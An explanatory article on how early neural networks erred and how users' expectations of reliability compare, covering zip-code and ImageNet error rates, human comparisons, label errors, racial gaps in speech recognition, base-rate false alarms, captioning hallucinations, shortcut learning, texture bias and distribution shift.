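# Errors of early neural networks and users' expectations of reliability

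## Neural networks, errors and expectations: the basic ideas

A neural network is a computer program that computes its answers using numbers fitted to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a person. In the 1980s researchers built neural networks to read handwritten zip codes. Later networks labelled photographs, transcribed speech, read medical images and held conversations, and all of them made mistakes. Users have often expected fewer mistakes than they got, or mistakes of a different kind. A person usually has the job of catching these mistakes, and someone who expects few has little reason to look for them.

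Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read chest X-rays. The network marks each film "pneumonia" or "clear", and a radiologist reviews its readings before they go to the patient's doctor.

### How a network learns from examples

The network takes in a film as a long list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The numbers pass through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer. The weights are random at first, so the scores are worthless. Training is the process of changing the weights.

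Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, set out the procedure for beginners. The training data come in pairs: an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, or *label*, that somebody has already attached to it. In one of their examples the input is a lung image and the label is a diagnosis on which expert radiologists agreed. For each pair the network computes its own output *ŷ*, and the squared distance between *ŷ* and *y* measures how far off it was. The average over all *N* training pairs is the *loss*:

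loss = (1/*N*) × Σ |*ŷ*(*xₙ*) − *y*(*xₙ*)|²

The training program then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss fastest. It makes that change and repeats the cycle until further changes bring little improvement. This method is called gradient descent.

The network processes every film with the same weights, and the loss is an average. So if a change to the weights brings ten outputs much nearer to their labels and pushes an eleventh a little further from its own, the loss falls and training keeps the change. Training therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any single film. Developers also don't want a loss of zero because, as Donner and colleagues explain, weights that fit the training examples perfectly make a network worse at handling new inputs. This is called overfitting.

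For this reason developers keep some examples back and test on those. Typically 70 or 80% of the data go into training, according to *A short introduction to Neural Networks* (2024), and the rest is split equally between a validation set, which helps developers adjust the network, and a final test set. A famous early case shows why testing is necessary. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues in 1989 trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits, taken from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office, and 2,549 printed ones. They held back another 2,707 digits of both kinds. After training, the network got 1.1% of the training digits wrong and 3.4% of the held-back digits, about three times the rate. All the test errors were on handwritten digits, so the test error rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%. The same network thus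 has several error rates, and each is hard to interpret without knowing which examples it was measured on.

The hospital's billing software works out a patient's age from a date of birth. If it fails for people born on 29 February, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, which fixes the error for every such patient. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent line for pneumonia, which is why developers use examples instead. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, regard errors as inherent in a statistical method, and a particular error as hard to correct because there is no explicit rule to change. Developers have to retrain the network, which changes weights that it also uses for all the other films. Finding the source of an error also takes more work. A tester of ordinary software looks for the bug in the code,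 but in a learned system it may also be in the data, as *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) points out.

A typical image classifier gives the same output for the same film every time, so its errors are not random like throws of dice. "Right 95 times in 100" describes a collection of films, and the five failures may all be of one sort, such as films of patients who were lying down. Wiesbrock and Großmann accordingly say that before anyone draws conclusions from a test set, it should cover the situations the system will meet, reflect how often they occur, and be large enough to give reliable statistics. If the hospital's own films differ from the ones in training (a *distribution shift*), the tested rate may no longer apply.

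### Which networks count as early

A network can be early because it is immature, meaning that its makers have only just built or deployed it, or because it is narrow, meaning that they trained it for one task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the opposite term, general-purpose, for systems that can perform a variety of tasks. Researchers now often treat narrow systems as a separate subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda linked to a scientific meeting that May, excludes them from its scope and gives self-driving cars as the example. An early network need not be old. A chest X-ray network that a hospital installs today is narrow, and for that hospital it is also immature, however well it has performed elsewhere.

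The digit readers of the 1980s were very narrow, with only ten possible answers. The next landmark is usually 2012 and the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) reports that AlexNet, the network that opened the modern period, had an error rate of 15.3% that year, nearly 11 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Programs could offer five guesses for each photograph, so AlexNet got all five wrong on about three photographs in twenty.

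Speech recognisers built on deep networks (networks with many layers) reached consumers at around the same time, and networks that read retinal photographs, skin lesions and X-rays followed later in the decade. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. It was broad from the start, since people could ask it about anything, but it counts as an early network because it was immature at its release. Broad systems still make errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

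### Misses, false alarms and who decides

An error rate combines mistakes with very different consequences. Suppose the hospital's network reads 1,000 films and 50 of the patients have pneumonia. The counts below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Network marks "pneumonia"** | correct: 40 | false alarm: 95 |
| **Network marks "clear"** | miss: 10 | correct: 855 |

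A *miss* is a failure to report something that is there, and a *false alarm* is a report of something that is not. The imaginary network makes 105 of these errors in total, a rate of 10.5%. Marking every film "clear" would produce only 50 errors, or 5%, but would find none of the sick patients. This is why specialists prefer separate figures for the two kinds of error. For the part of the ImageNet contest where programs had to find every object in a picture, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) uses *recall*, which drops with each object missed, and *precision*, which drops with each spurious detection. The imaginary network finds 80% of the pneumonias (its recall), and only about 30% of its alarms are correct (its precision).

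False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. If the radiologist opens every film marked "pneumonia", she will see all 95 false alarms. The ten misses are among 865 films marked "clear", and she will find them only if she reads those too.

The table can be filled in only if somebody knows which patients are ill. During development, this information comes from the labels. Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever determines the correct output. In *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, Seca (2021) observes that the data serve as the oracle in machine learning, but do not always represent the problem correctly. In the zip-code study, Le Cun and colleagues attributed about a quarter of their test errors to wrong labels and about half to an earlier processing step that had separated the digits badly. Some of the other images were ambiguous even to people, and a few errors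 had no apparent explanation. Much of the 3.4% error rate therefore had little to do with the network itself, though a post office would still have misrouted a letter because of a badly separated digit.

In a hospital, the person judging whether the network made an error is more likely to be an expert, though it is better to have several experts who agree. A single radiologist who overrules the network counts the disagreement as the network's error, but the radiologist may be mistaken. Chatbot users often have neither a label nor an expert to check an answer against, so they have to judge it themselves. This is difficult when they asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

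### Reliability, belief, trust and reliance

Suppose the network misses one in five pneumonias on the hospital's films, which is a fact about its *reliability*. The radiologist has read the sales brochure and thinks it misses one in fifty, which is her *belief*. She feels comfortable leaving the films it marks as clear to the network, and this attitude is *trust*. When 200 films are waiting, she signs off those marked clear without opening them, which is *reliance*. A colleague watching her could observe her reliance, but not her belief or trust.

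People often confuse trust with related ideas such as belief and reliance, and researchers have done so too. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See found published definitions of trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They distinguished these using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. A radiologist may lose trust in an aid after one bad case but keep signing off on its results because her queue is no shorter.

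Because trust and reliance differ, a result about trust may be only weak evidence about reliance. Researchers measure trust by asking people, commonly with a questionnaire of a dozen items, and reliance by watching what they do. One measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If the radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the network's output is 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, and the weight is 0.75. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments that were both presented as measuring trust. One measured the share of cases in which participants followed the machine, and the other used a survey score. The paper also cites an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues,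 whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Older papers call these misuse and disuse. Neither can be measured only by how often users agree with a network. A radiologist who accepts every reading from a very accurate network will be right about most patients without showing that she can tell a good reading from a bad one. Studies that can detect the difference are recent and few. Raees and Papangelis found 22, and the participants in 20 of them were novices, so how trained professionals behave is still largely unknown.

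### From an error to a check

The network makes errors at some rate and of certain kinds. The radiologist's expectations about both may come more from the brochure, or from the confidence score beside each reading, than from the test results. The score may have poor *calibration*, meaning that it doesn't closely match the network's actual accuracy. When she notices an error, she gets her first real evidence against which to check her expectations, and her trust may fall a little or a great deal. Her trust and workload then affect how closely she examines the next film, and whether she searches it herself or relies on the network's mark instead (*automation bias*).

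Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, putting the benefits of those controllers at risk. Neither case involved a neural network, but much of the evidence on belief and trust comes from older automation like this. How well that evidence applies to neural networks depends on whether people treat a network as they treat an autopilot.

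The radiologist's expectation also affects how closely she checks the network's results, and therefore how many errors she notices. Only the errors she notices can correct her expectation. If she believes that the network almost never misses a pneumonia, she will not open the films it marked as clear, so the ten misses among them will not change her mind.

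## How often early networks were wrong

Published error rates for early networks range from about 1% to 45%. Part of that variation comes from differences in task and year, and much of the rest comes from the choice of test cases.

### Handwritten digits

The 1989 zip-code reader built by Le Cun and colleagues misread about 4.6% of its handwritten test digits. A zip code has five digits, and one wrong digit can send a letter to the wrong town. If errors fell on digits independently, about 21% of zip codes would contain at least one misread digit (1 − 0.954⁵ ≈ 0.21). In practice, the errors probably cluster on badly written envelopes, which would make the share of misread codes somewhat smaller.

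A post office can lower the error rate by rejecting the network's unclear answers. The network had ten output units, one for each digit, and training pushed the correct unit towards +1 and the other nine towards −1. A clear 7 should give one high output and nine low ones, while a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 may give two high outputs or none. Le Cun and colleagues accepted an answer only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second highest was below another, and the gap between the two was large enough. Rejecting 5.7% of all the test digits brought the error rate down from 3.4% to 1%. For handwritten digits alone, they had to reject 9% to reach 1%. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes an earlier reader by several of the same researchers, which also rejected a small percentage of digits as unclassifiable.

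The 1% error rate would probably have been slightly higher on new mail, because Le Cun and colleagues, as they acknowledged, set the thresholds using the test digits themselves. The rate also excludes the hardest digits, which the network rejects and a person has to read. If 9% of digits are rejected, and these rejections are also independent of one another, about 38% of zip codes contain at least one digit that needs a clerk.

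### ImageNet and top-5 error

The ImageNet contest was a much harder test, with 1,000 possible answers and a test set of 100,000 photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each photograph had a single label, but a picture of a kitchen might show a dozen of the 1,000 objects, with nothing to indicate which one was labelled, so the organisers allowed five guesses. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong.

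Russakovsky and colleagues also tried *top-1 error*, which counts only the program's highest-scoring answer, and a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the contest entries the same way, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. That was reasonable for choosing a winner, but someone using a program that displays one answer per photograph will see its top-1 error, which can't be lower than its top-5 error and is usually higher.

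The winners' error rates fell quickly once deep networks entered. The figures below are for entries that used only the contest's own training photographs.

| Year | Winning entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | average of several deep networks | 11.7% |
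| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deeper and wider network | 6.7% |

The better-known figure of 15.3% for AlexNet comes from a version trained on extra photographs. The test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the error rates of 16.4% and 6.7% can be compared directly. The categories were slightly different in earlier years.

These averages cover categories of very different difficulty. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry achieved between 2012 and 2014. On this generous measure, accuracy was 100% for 121 of the 1,000 categories, including red foxes and stingrays, but only 59% for the hardest. The difficult categories included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. Animals, plants and other natural things averaged 97.0%, against 92.8% for man-made objects. A user who tried one of these programs on foxes would have formed a much higher opinion of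 it than one who tried it on water bottles.

### The comparison with people

Russakovsky and colleagues also had two people take the ImageNet test. A web page showed each of them a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and they could choose up to five categories. They averaged about one photograph a minute, although some kinds of dog, bird and monkey took several minutes each. One person had practised longer than the other.

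| | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practised annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Less practised annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

Whether GoogLeNet was "better than humans" in 2014 depended on which person it was compared with. It made about half as many errors as the less practised annotator, but the more practised annotator beat it by 1.7 percentage points, or about 25 photographs out of 1,500. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Two annotators are too few to represent people in general, and both had trained specially for the test. An untrained person would have done worse, since Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for anyone who hadn't learned the list of categories.

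Nearly half of the less practised annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. The more practised annotator made 24% of their errors this way and another 37% by confusing similar kinds of animal, in a test set that had more than 120 breeds of dog. Such confusions made up only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved something small or thin, such as an ant on a flower stem or the sunglasses on a standing person, and the more practised annotator made no errors of that sort. Another 13% involved photographs to which someone had applied a colour or contrast filter. The result therefore depended on the mix of photographs as well as the annotator, and the human lead would have been larger with fewer dogs and more small or thin objects.

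The two annotators also tended to err on different photographs. They both labelled 204 of the same photographs and were both wrong on only five. If they had worked as a pair and always chosen the right answer when either of them had it, their error rate would have been 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. Real pairs would do less well, because they would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

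### Wrong labels and minor mistakes

As in the zip-code test, some of these errors came from wrong labels. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels among the 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. Later estimates are much higher. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in the contest's validation set, had online workers check them, and put the rate above 5.8% (cited in Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*). The two studies used different photographs and methods. Russakovsky and colleagues were inspecting the mistakes of GoogLeNet and one annotator, so they would probably have missed a wrong label that both agreed with.

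Wrong labels have little effect on an error rate of 28%, but they may account for a large share of the apparent errors once the rate falls to a few per cent. Peychev and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a panel of experts reviewed 676 supposed mistakes by two leading networks. In 298 cases, or 44%, the network's answer was correct, the photograph was ambiguous, or the label was faulty. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet photographs show more than one object. A photograph labelled "ox" may also contain a barn and a fence, and top-1 scoring counts the answer "barn" as wrong. When researchers accept any object that is in the picture, the best networks score over 95%.

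The remaining errors still differ in how bad they are. Expert panels are too slow to review hundreds of networks, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to sort the errors and ran it on 962 of them. For each error it looks for the most forgivable explanation:

- **The answer is defensible.** The network answers "tusker" for an African elephant, or names a second object that is also in the photograph.
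- **The answer is close.** It calls a French horn a cornet, or gives a fish that has no category of its own the name of a similar fish.
- **The photograph is misleading.** The object is an unusual example of its kind, or the network names something that often appears in such scenes, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask and mountains.
- **There is no explanation.** The program counts whatever is left as a severe failure.

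Severe failures made up a smaller portion of the errors in more accurate networks. For man-made objects, the portion fell slowly as accuracy rose, then about three times as fast above roughly 93% accuracy. For living things it fell steadily. Among equally accurate networks, those trained on more images also had a smaller portion of severe failures.

Falling error rates therefore understate the improvement since the early networks. In a hypothetical case, if the error rate fell from 20% to 5% and the share of those errors that are severe fell from a half to a fifth, the rate of severe errors would drop from 10% to 1%. That is a tenfold improvement, compared with a fourfold improvement in the overall error rate. Someone who judges an early network by its error rate alone will also tend to underestimate how strange its mistakes are.

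The sorting is only approximate. Peychev and colleagues checked it against 378 errors of one network that the expert panel had explained. Their program found no explanation for 62 of them, and for the others it chose the same explanation as the experts 73% of the time. "Severe" also refers to how far the answer is from the truth, not how much harm it does. ImageNet has separate categories for two kinds of mushroom, agarics and boletes. Confusing them would presumably count as a close answer, but could be a serious mistake for somebody picking mushrooms to eat.

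### Speech recognition and who is speaking

A transcript can be partly right, so researchers measure speech recognisers by *word error rate*:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*N* is the number of words in a correct transcript made by a person. *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the machine replaced, left out and inserted. If a speaker says "the doctor will see you now" and the machine writes "the doctor we'll see now", it has replaced one of the six words and left out another, so the rate is 0.33.

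Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured the word error rate of products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers in California. They matched 2,141 short snippets from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length, almost 20 hours of speech in total. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

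All five products had higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 0.45 and 0.23. Apple's product may have been at a disadvantage because it produced its transcript while the audio was still playing. Averaged over the five products, the rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.17 for white women. A company that pooled all the snippets would have reported a rate of about 0.27, which is much too low for Black speakers and much too high for white speakers.

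Averages also don't show how often a transcript is useless. If we count a transcript as useless when more than half its words are wrong, this happened with 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. Someone dictating medical notes, or a deaf person relying on subtitles, would probably care more about this difference than about the averages.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap, and their results point to the part of the software that turns sound into words. Unfamiliar words were not the cause, since the products' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group used. Grammar apparently wasn't either. The companies do not publish the part of their software that predicts the next word, but three public models that do the same job predicted the Black speakers' words better on average than the white speakers' words. The gap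 was also just as wide when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

Dialect also seems to affect error rates. In a sample of 150 snippets from Black speakers, error rates were higher where the speaker used more features of African American Vernacular English. The speakers in Rochester used few of them, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. But there were only 13 speakers in Rochester. The recordings of Black and white speakers also came from separate collections, so differences in region or recording may explain some of the gap. The products tested date from around 2019, and the gap may be different in those on sale now.

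### Why most alarms can be false

An error rate can mislead even when it is the same for everyone, because the number of false alarms depends on the rarity of what the network is looking for. Suppose a network screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its *sensitivity* (also called recall), here the share of ill people it flags, is 95%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears, is also 95%.

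| | 100 people have the disease | 9,900 people do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Network flags** | 95 | 495 |
| **Network clears** | 5 | 9,405 |

The network is right about 9,500 people out of 10,000, so a brochure could truthfully describe it as 95% accurate. But it raises 590 alarms and only 95 of them are correct, which is 16%. The general rule, with *p* for the share of people who are ill, is:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

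A doctor who reads "95%" in the brochure and expects 95 in 100 alarms to be right has confused the share of ill people whom the network flags with the share of flagged people who are ill. The test set may encourage this mistake. Developers often want plenty of examples of a disease, and if half the people in their test set are ill and the specificity is also 95%, then 95% of the alarms there will be correct. With the same network, the figure falls to 83% for a disease that 20% of people have, and to 16% for one that 1% have. At 1%, the specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the alarms to be correct.

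In the clinic, this doctor will see about five false alarms for every true one, and may conclude that the network is broken even though it is performing as it did in testing. Its "clear" results are much more reliable, since only five of the 9,410 people who get one are ill.

### Image descriptions from 2017 to 2025

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tested nine models, from early networks to recent chatbots, on describing a picture in a sentence. Because they began the work in 2019, they could include early programs that no longer run on current computers. Four of the models were early networks from 2017 to 2022: Up-Down Captioner, Meshed-Memory Transformer, OSCAR and OFA. The other five were multimodal large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots that accept images: GPT-4, Gemini, GPT4-o1,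 GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

The models described 200 pictures. Half were picked at random from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The other half were film scenes that research assistants had chosen because understanding them requires some reasoning about people's behaviour. In one, a nurse gives a boy an injection. The 2017 captioner described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", which is accurate but leaves out the injection.

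Murlidaran and Eckstein collected 20 descriptions of each picture from online workers and had another 50 workers vote for the best, which became the standard for that picture. A language model converted each description into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A description's score was the similarity between its list and the standard's. These scores agreed with human raters better than the raters agreed with one another.

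The early networks scored about as well as the four lowest-ranked human descriptions on the everyday photographs, but far below them on the film scenes. The newer models scored close to the four top-ranked human descriptions on both sets. Because the film scenes were available online, the newer models might have been trained on them, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test with 100 pictures of their own that had never been online. The newer models again scored close to the human descriptions, and OFA, the only early network in this test, again scored well below them.

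They also sorted the errors into five types. Descriptions with no errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the standard, and each type of error lowered it by a different amount.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Average similarity when present | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | mentions an object that isn't there | 0.38 | very few |
| Detection | misses an object that matters | 0.41 | very few |
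| Recognition | sees an object but misnames it | 0.41 | very few |
| Scene understanding | recognises an object that matters but leaves it out | 0.47 | few |
| Spatial dependence | relies on different parts of the picture from people | 0.56 | still present |

The early networks made all of these errors. They made the first four types, which did the most damage to descriptions, significantly more often on film scenes than on everyday photographs. The 2017 captioner missed a flashlight in one scene, mistook a doorway for a mirror in another, and mentioned a frisbee where there was none. The newer models made almost none of the first four types of error on either set, though Gemini mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun.

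Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film scenes but did not go away. To find them, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each picture at a time, in three positions, and compared how much each covering changed people's and models' descriptions. A model can make such an error and still describe the scene correctly, for example by recognizing a fire from the smoke while people look at the flames. The measure is also noisy because it is based on a correlation across only three positions.

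The comparison between the early networks and the newer models is imperfect because the researchers assessed them differently. For the early networks, Murlidaran and Eckstein could inspect which objects the software had detected. The makers of the newer models do not publish their workings, so the researchers had to ask the models questions, such as whether a person next to a wall was holding anything. Such a question may help a model find an object it had missed, and a detection error would then count as an error of scene understanding. The newer models were also told to guess what was happening and leave out irrelevant objects, which probably made their sentences more like the human ones.

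A test on two hundred pictures can show a large improvement, but it can't establish that an error has disappeared. Gemini did not hallucinate on any of them, but a model that hallucinated on 1.5% of such pictures would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. The task also required only one sentence, which gives a model few chances to hallucinate. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the newer models see as well as people do, and cite other studies in which such models had trouble with counting, orientation and the positions of objects.

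## Errors caused by shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A network can do well on a test by using a feature that has no lasting connection with the right answer. Suppose developers collect 1,000 photographs each of cows and camels for a program that tells them apart. In the cow photographs, 950 of the animals stand on grass and 50 on sand, and the numbers are reversed for the camels. A program that uses only the ground will classify 95% of these photographs correctly. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a *shortcut* as a rule like this, which performs well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. They describe networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and note that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

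### How a shortcut forms

Suppose many animals in these photographs are far away or partly hidden, so a rule based on the animal's outline gets only 90% of them right. If the program outputs 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, each wrong answer adds a squared distance of 1 and each right answer adds nothing, so the loss is the share of wrong answers. That is 0.10 for the outline rule and 0.05 for the ground rule. Gradient descent therefore favours the ground rule, because the loss formula has no term for what the developers meant by "cow".

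The developers then test the program on photographs they held back. They picked these at random from the same collection, so about 95% of the cows in the test also stand on grass. The problem appears only when the program is used on photographs of animals in other settings.

| Photographs | Ground rule | Outline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 95% right | 90% right |
| Held-back photographs from the same collection | 95% | 90% |
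| New region, both animals equally often on grass and sand | 50% | 90% |
| New region, 95% of cows on sand and 95% of camels on grass | 5% | 90% |

The developers see only the first two rows, so they would choose the ground rule. A real network would probably use both cues, and its accuracy in a new region would fall between the two columns. Overfitting, by contrast, would show up on the held-back photographs.

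Geirhos and Jacobsen's team demonstrated the problem with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed. A person would have sorted the pictures by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on position, shape or pixel count all fit the training pictures, so nothing in those pictures favored the rule the researchers intended.

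A shortcut can form even when the network is able to learn the intended rule. Monin (2026) trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). Networks of this design could reach 95% accuracy on plain images. Monin then added one coloured pixel to the corner of every training image, which revealed the answer, and tested the networks on images with and without the pixel. In many runs, the two accuracies rose together at first, and a large gap opened only later. In others, which differed only in their random starting point, no lasting gap appeared. A statistical model using only data from the training process could predict an approaching gap with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy fell to 58% for a different type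 of network.

People have misread animals' test results in the same way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to tell apart subtly different colours on the walls of a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

### Texture and shape

Some shortcuts use part of the object itself. A patch of fur with the right pattern is good evidence of a cat, but the pattern alone doesn't make something a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks relied on such patterns. CNNs (convolutional neural networks), such as AlexNet and GoogLeNet, were the standard image networks of the 2010s. The researchers made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using software that repaints one image in the style of another.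 People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, following instructions that did not mention shape or texture. Four networks classified the same pictures.

The usual measure, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out as a formula, is:

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

*N*(shape) is the number of pictures for which the answer matches the shape, and *N*(texture) the number for which it matches the texture.

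| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks' bias toward texture came at least partly from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%. It was also more accurate than the original on every kind of image distortion they tried except blurring. They then tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show a whole outline. Its top-5 accuracy was 70% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the repainted version. Networks could evidently do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like.

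Researchers now disagree about whether "texture" is the right name for what these networks use. The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the repainted pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows that the supposed texture can contain traces of outlines. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately. They concluded that CNNs rely mostly on local shape (perhaps the edge of an ear), and newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

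*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) nevertheless reports that standard image networks still favour texture, and that using language in training moves them towards shape. Like the 2018 study, it tests networks on pictures that set shape against texture, so the objections to that study may apply here too. The result with small patches is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a choice between conflicting cues, and it fits either account, since a small patch can contain both texture and a bit of outline.

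### New photographs from the same source

Networks can also lose accuracy without any obvious shortcut, because new inputs are slightly different. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test as similar to the old one as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new test than on the old one.

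| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original photographs | Top-1 accuracy, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

PNASNet's top-5 error rose from about 4% on the old photographs to about 10% on the new ones, a loss of roughly five years of progress. Its error went from below the 5.1% of the more practised annotator in Russakovsky and colleagues' contest study to about twice that. But the annotator's score comes from the original contest, and a person might also do worse on the new photographs.

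Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one percentage point. Many researchers would have suspected the old test itself. They had been using the same photographs for nearly a decade, and might have gradually tailored their networks to them. In that case the later networks, which had gone through more of this tailoring, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across all the networks, the results lay close to a straight line:

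new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Because the slope is greater than 1, a network that scored one point higher than another on the old test tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidates. This explanation is unsettling because the two sets of photographs came from the same website and went through nearly the same checks. Someone could have relied on the old test to choose between two networks, since the order hardly changed, but not to predict how many errors to expect.

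Newer results on these photographs depend on how the network learned. CLIP, released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images on the web and can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without further training. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives CLIP's accuracy before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on a particular task, here ImageNet). The WISE-FT method averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

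| Test | CLIP as released | After ordinary fine-tuning | After WISE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and similar (ImageNet-R) | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% |

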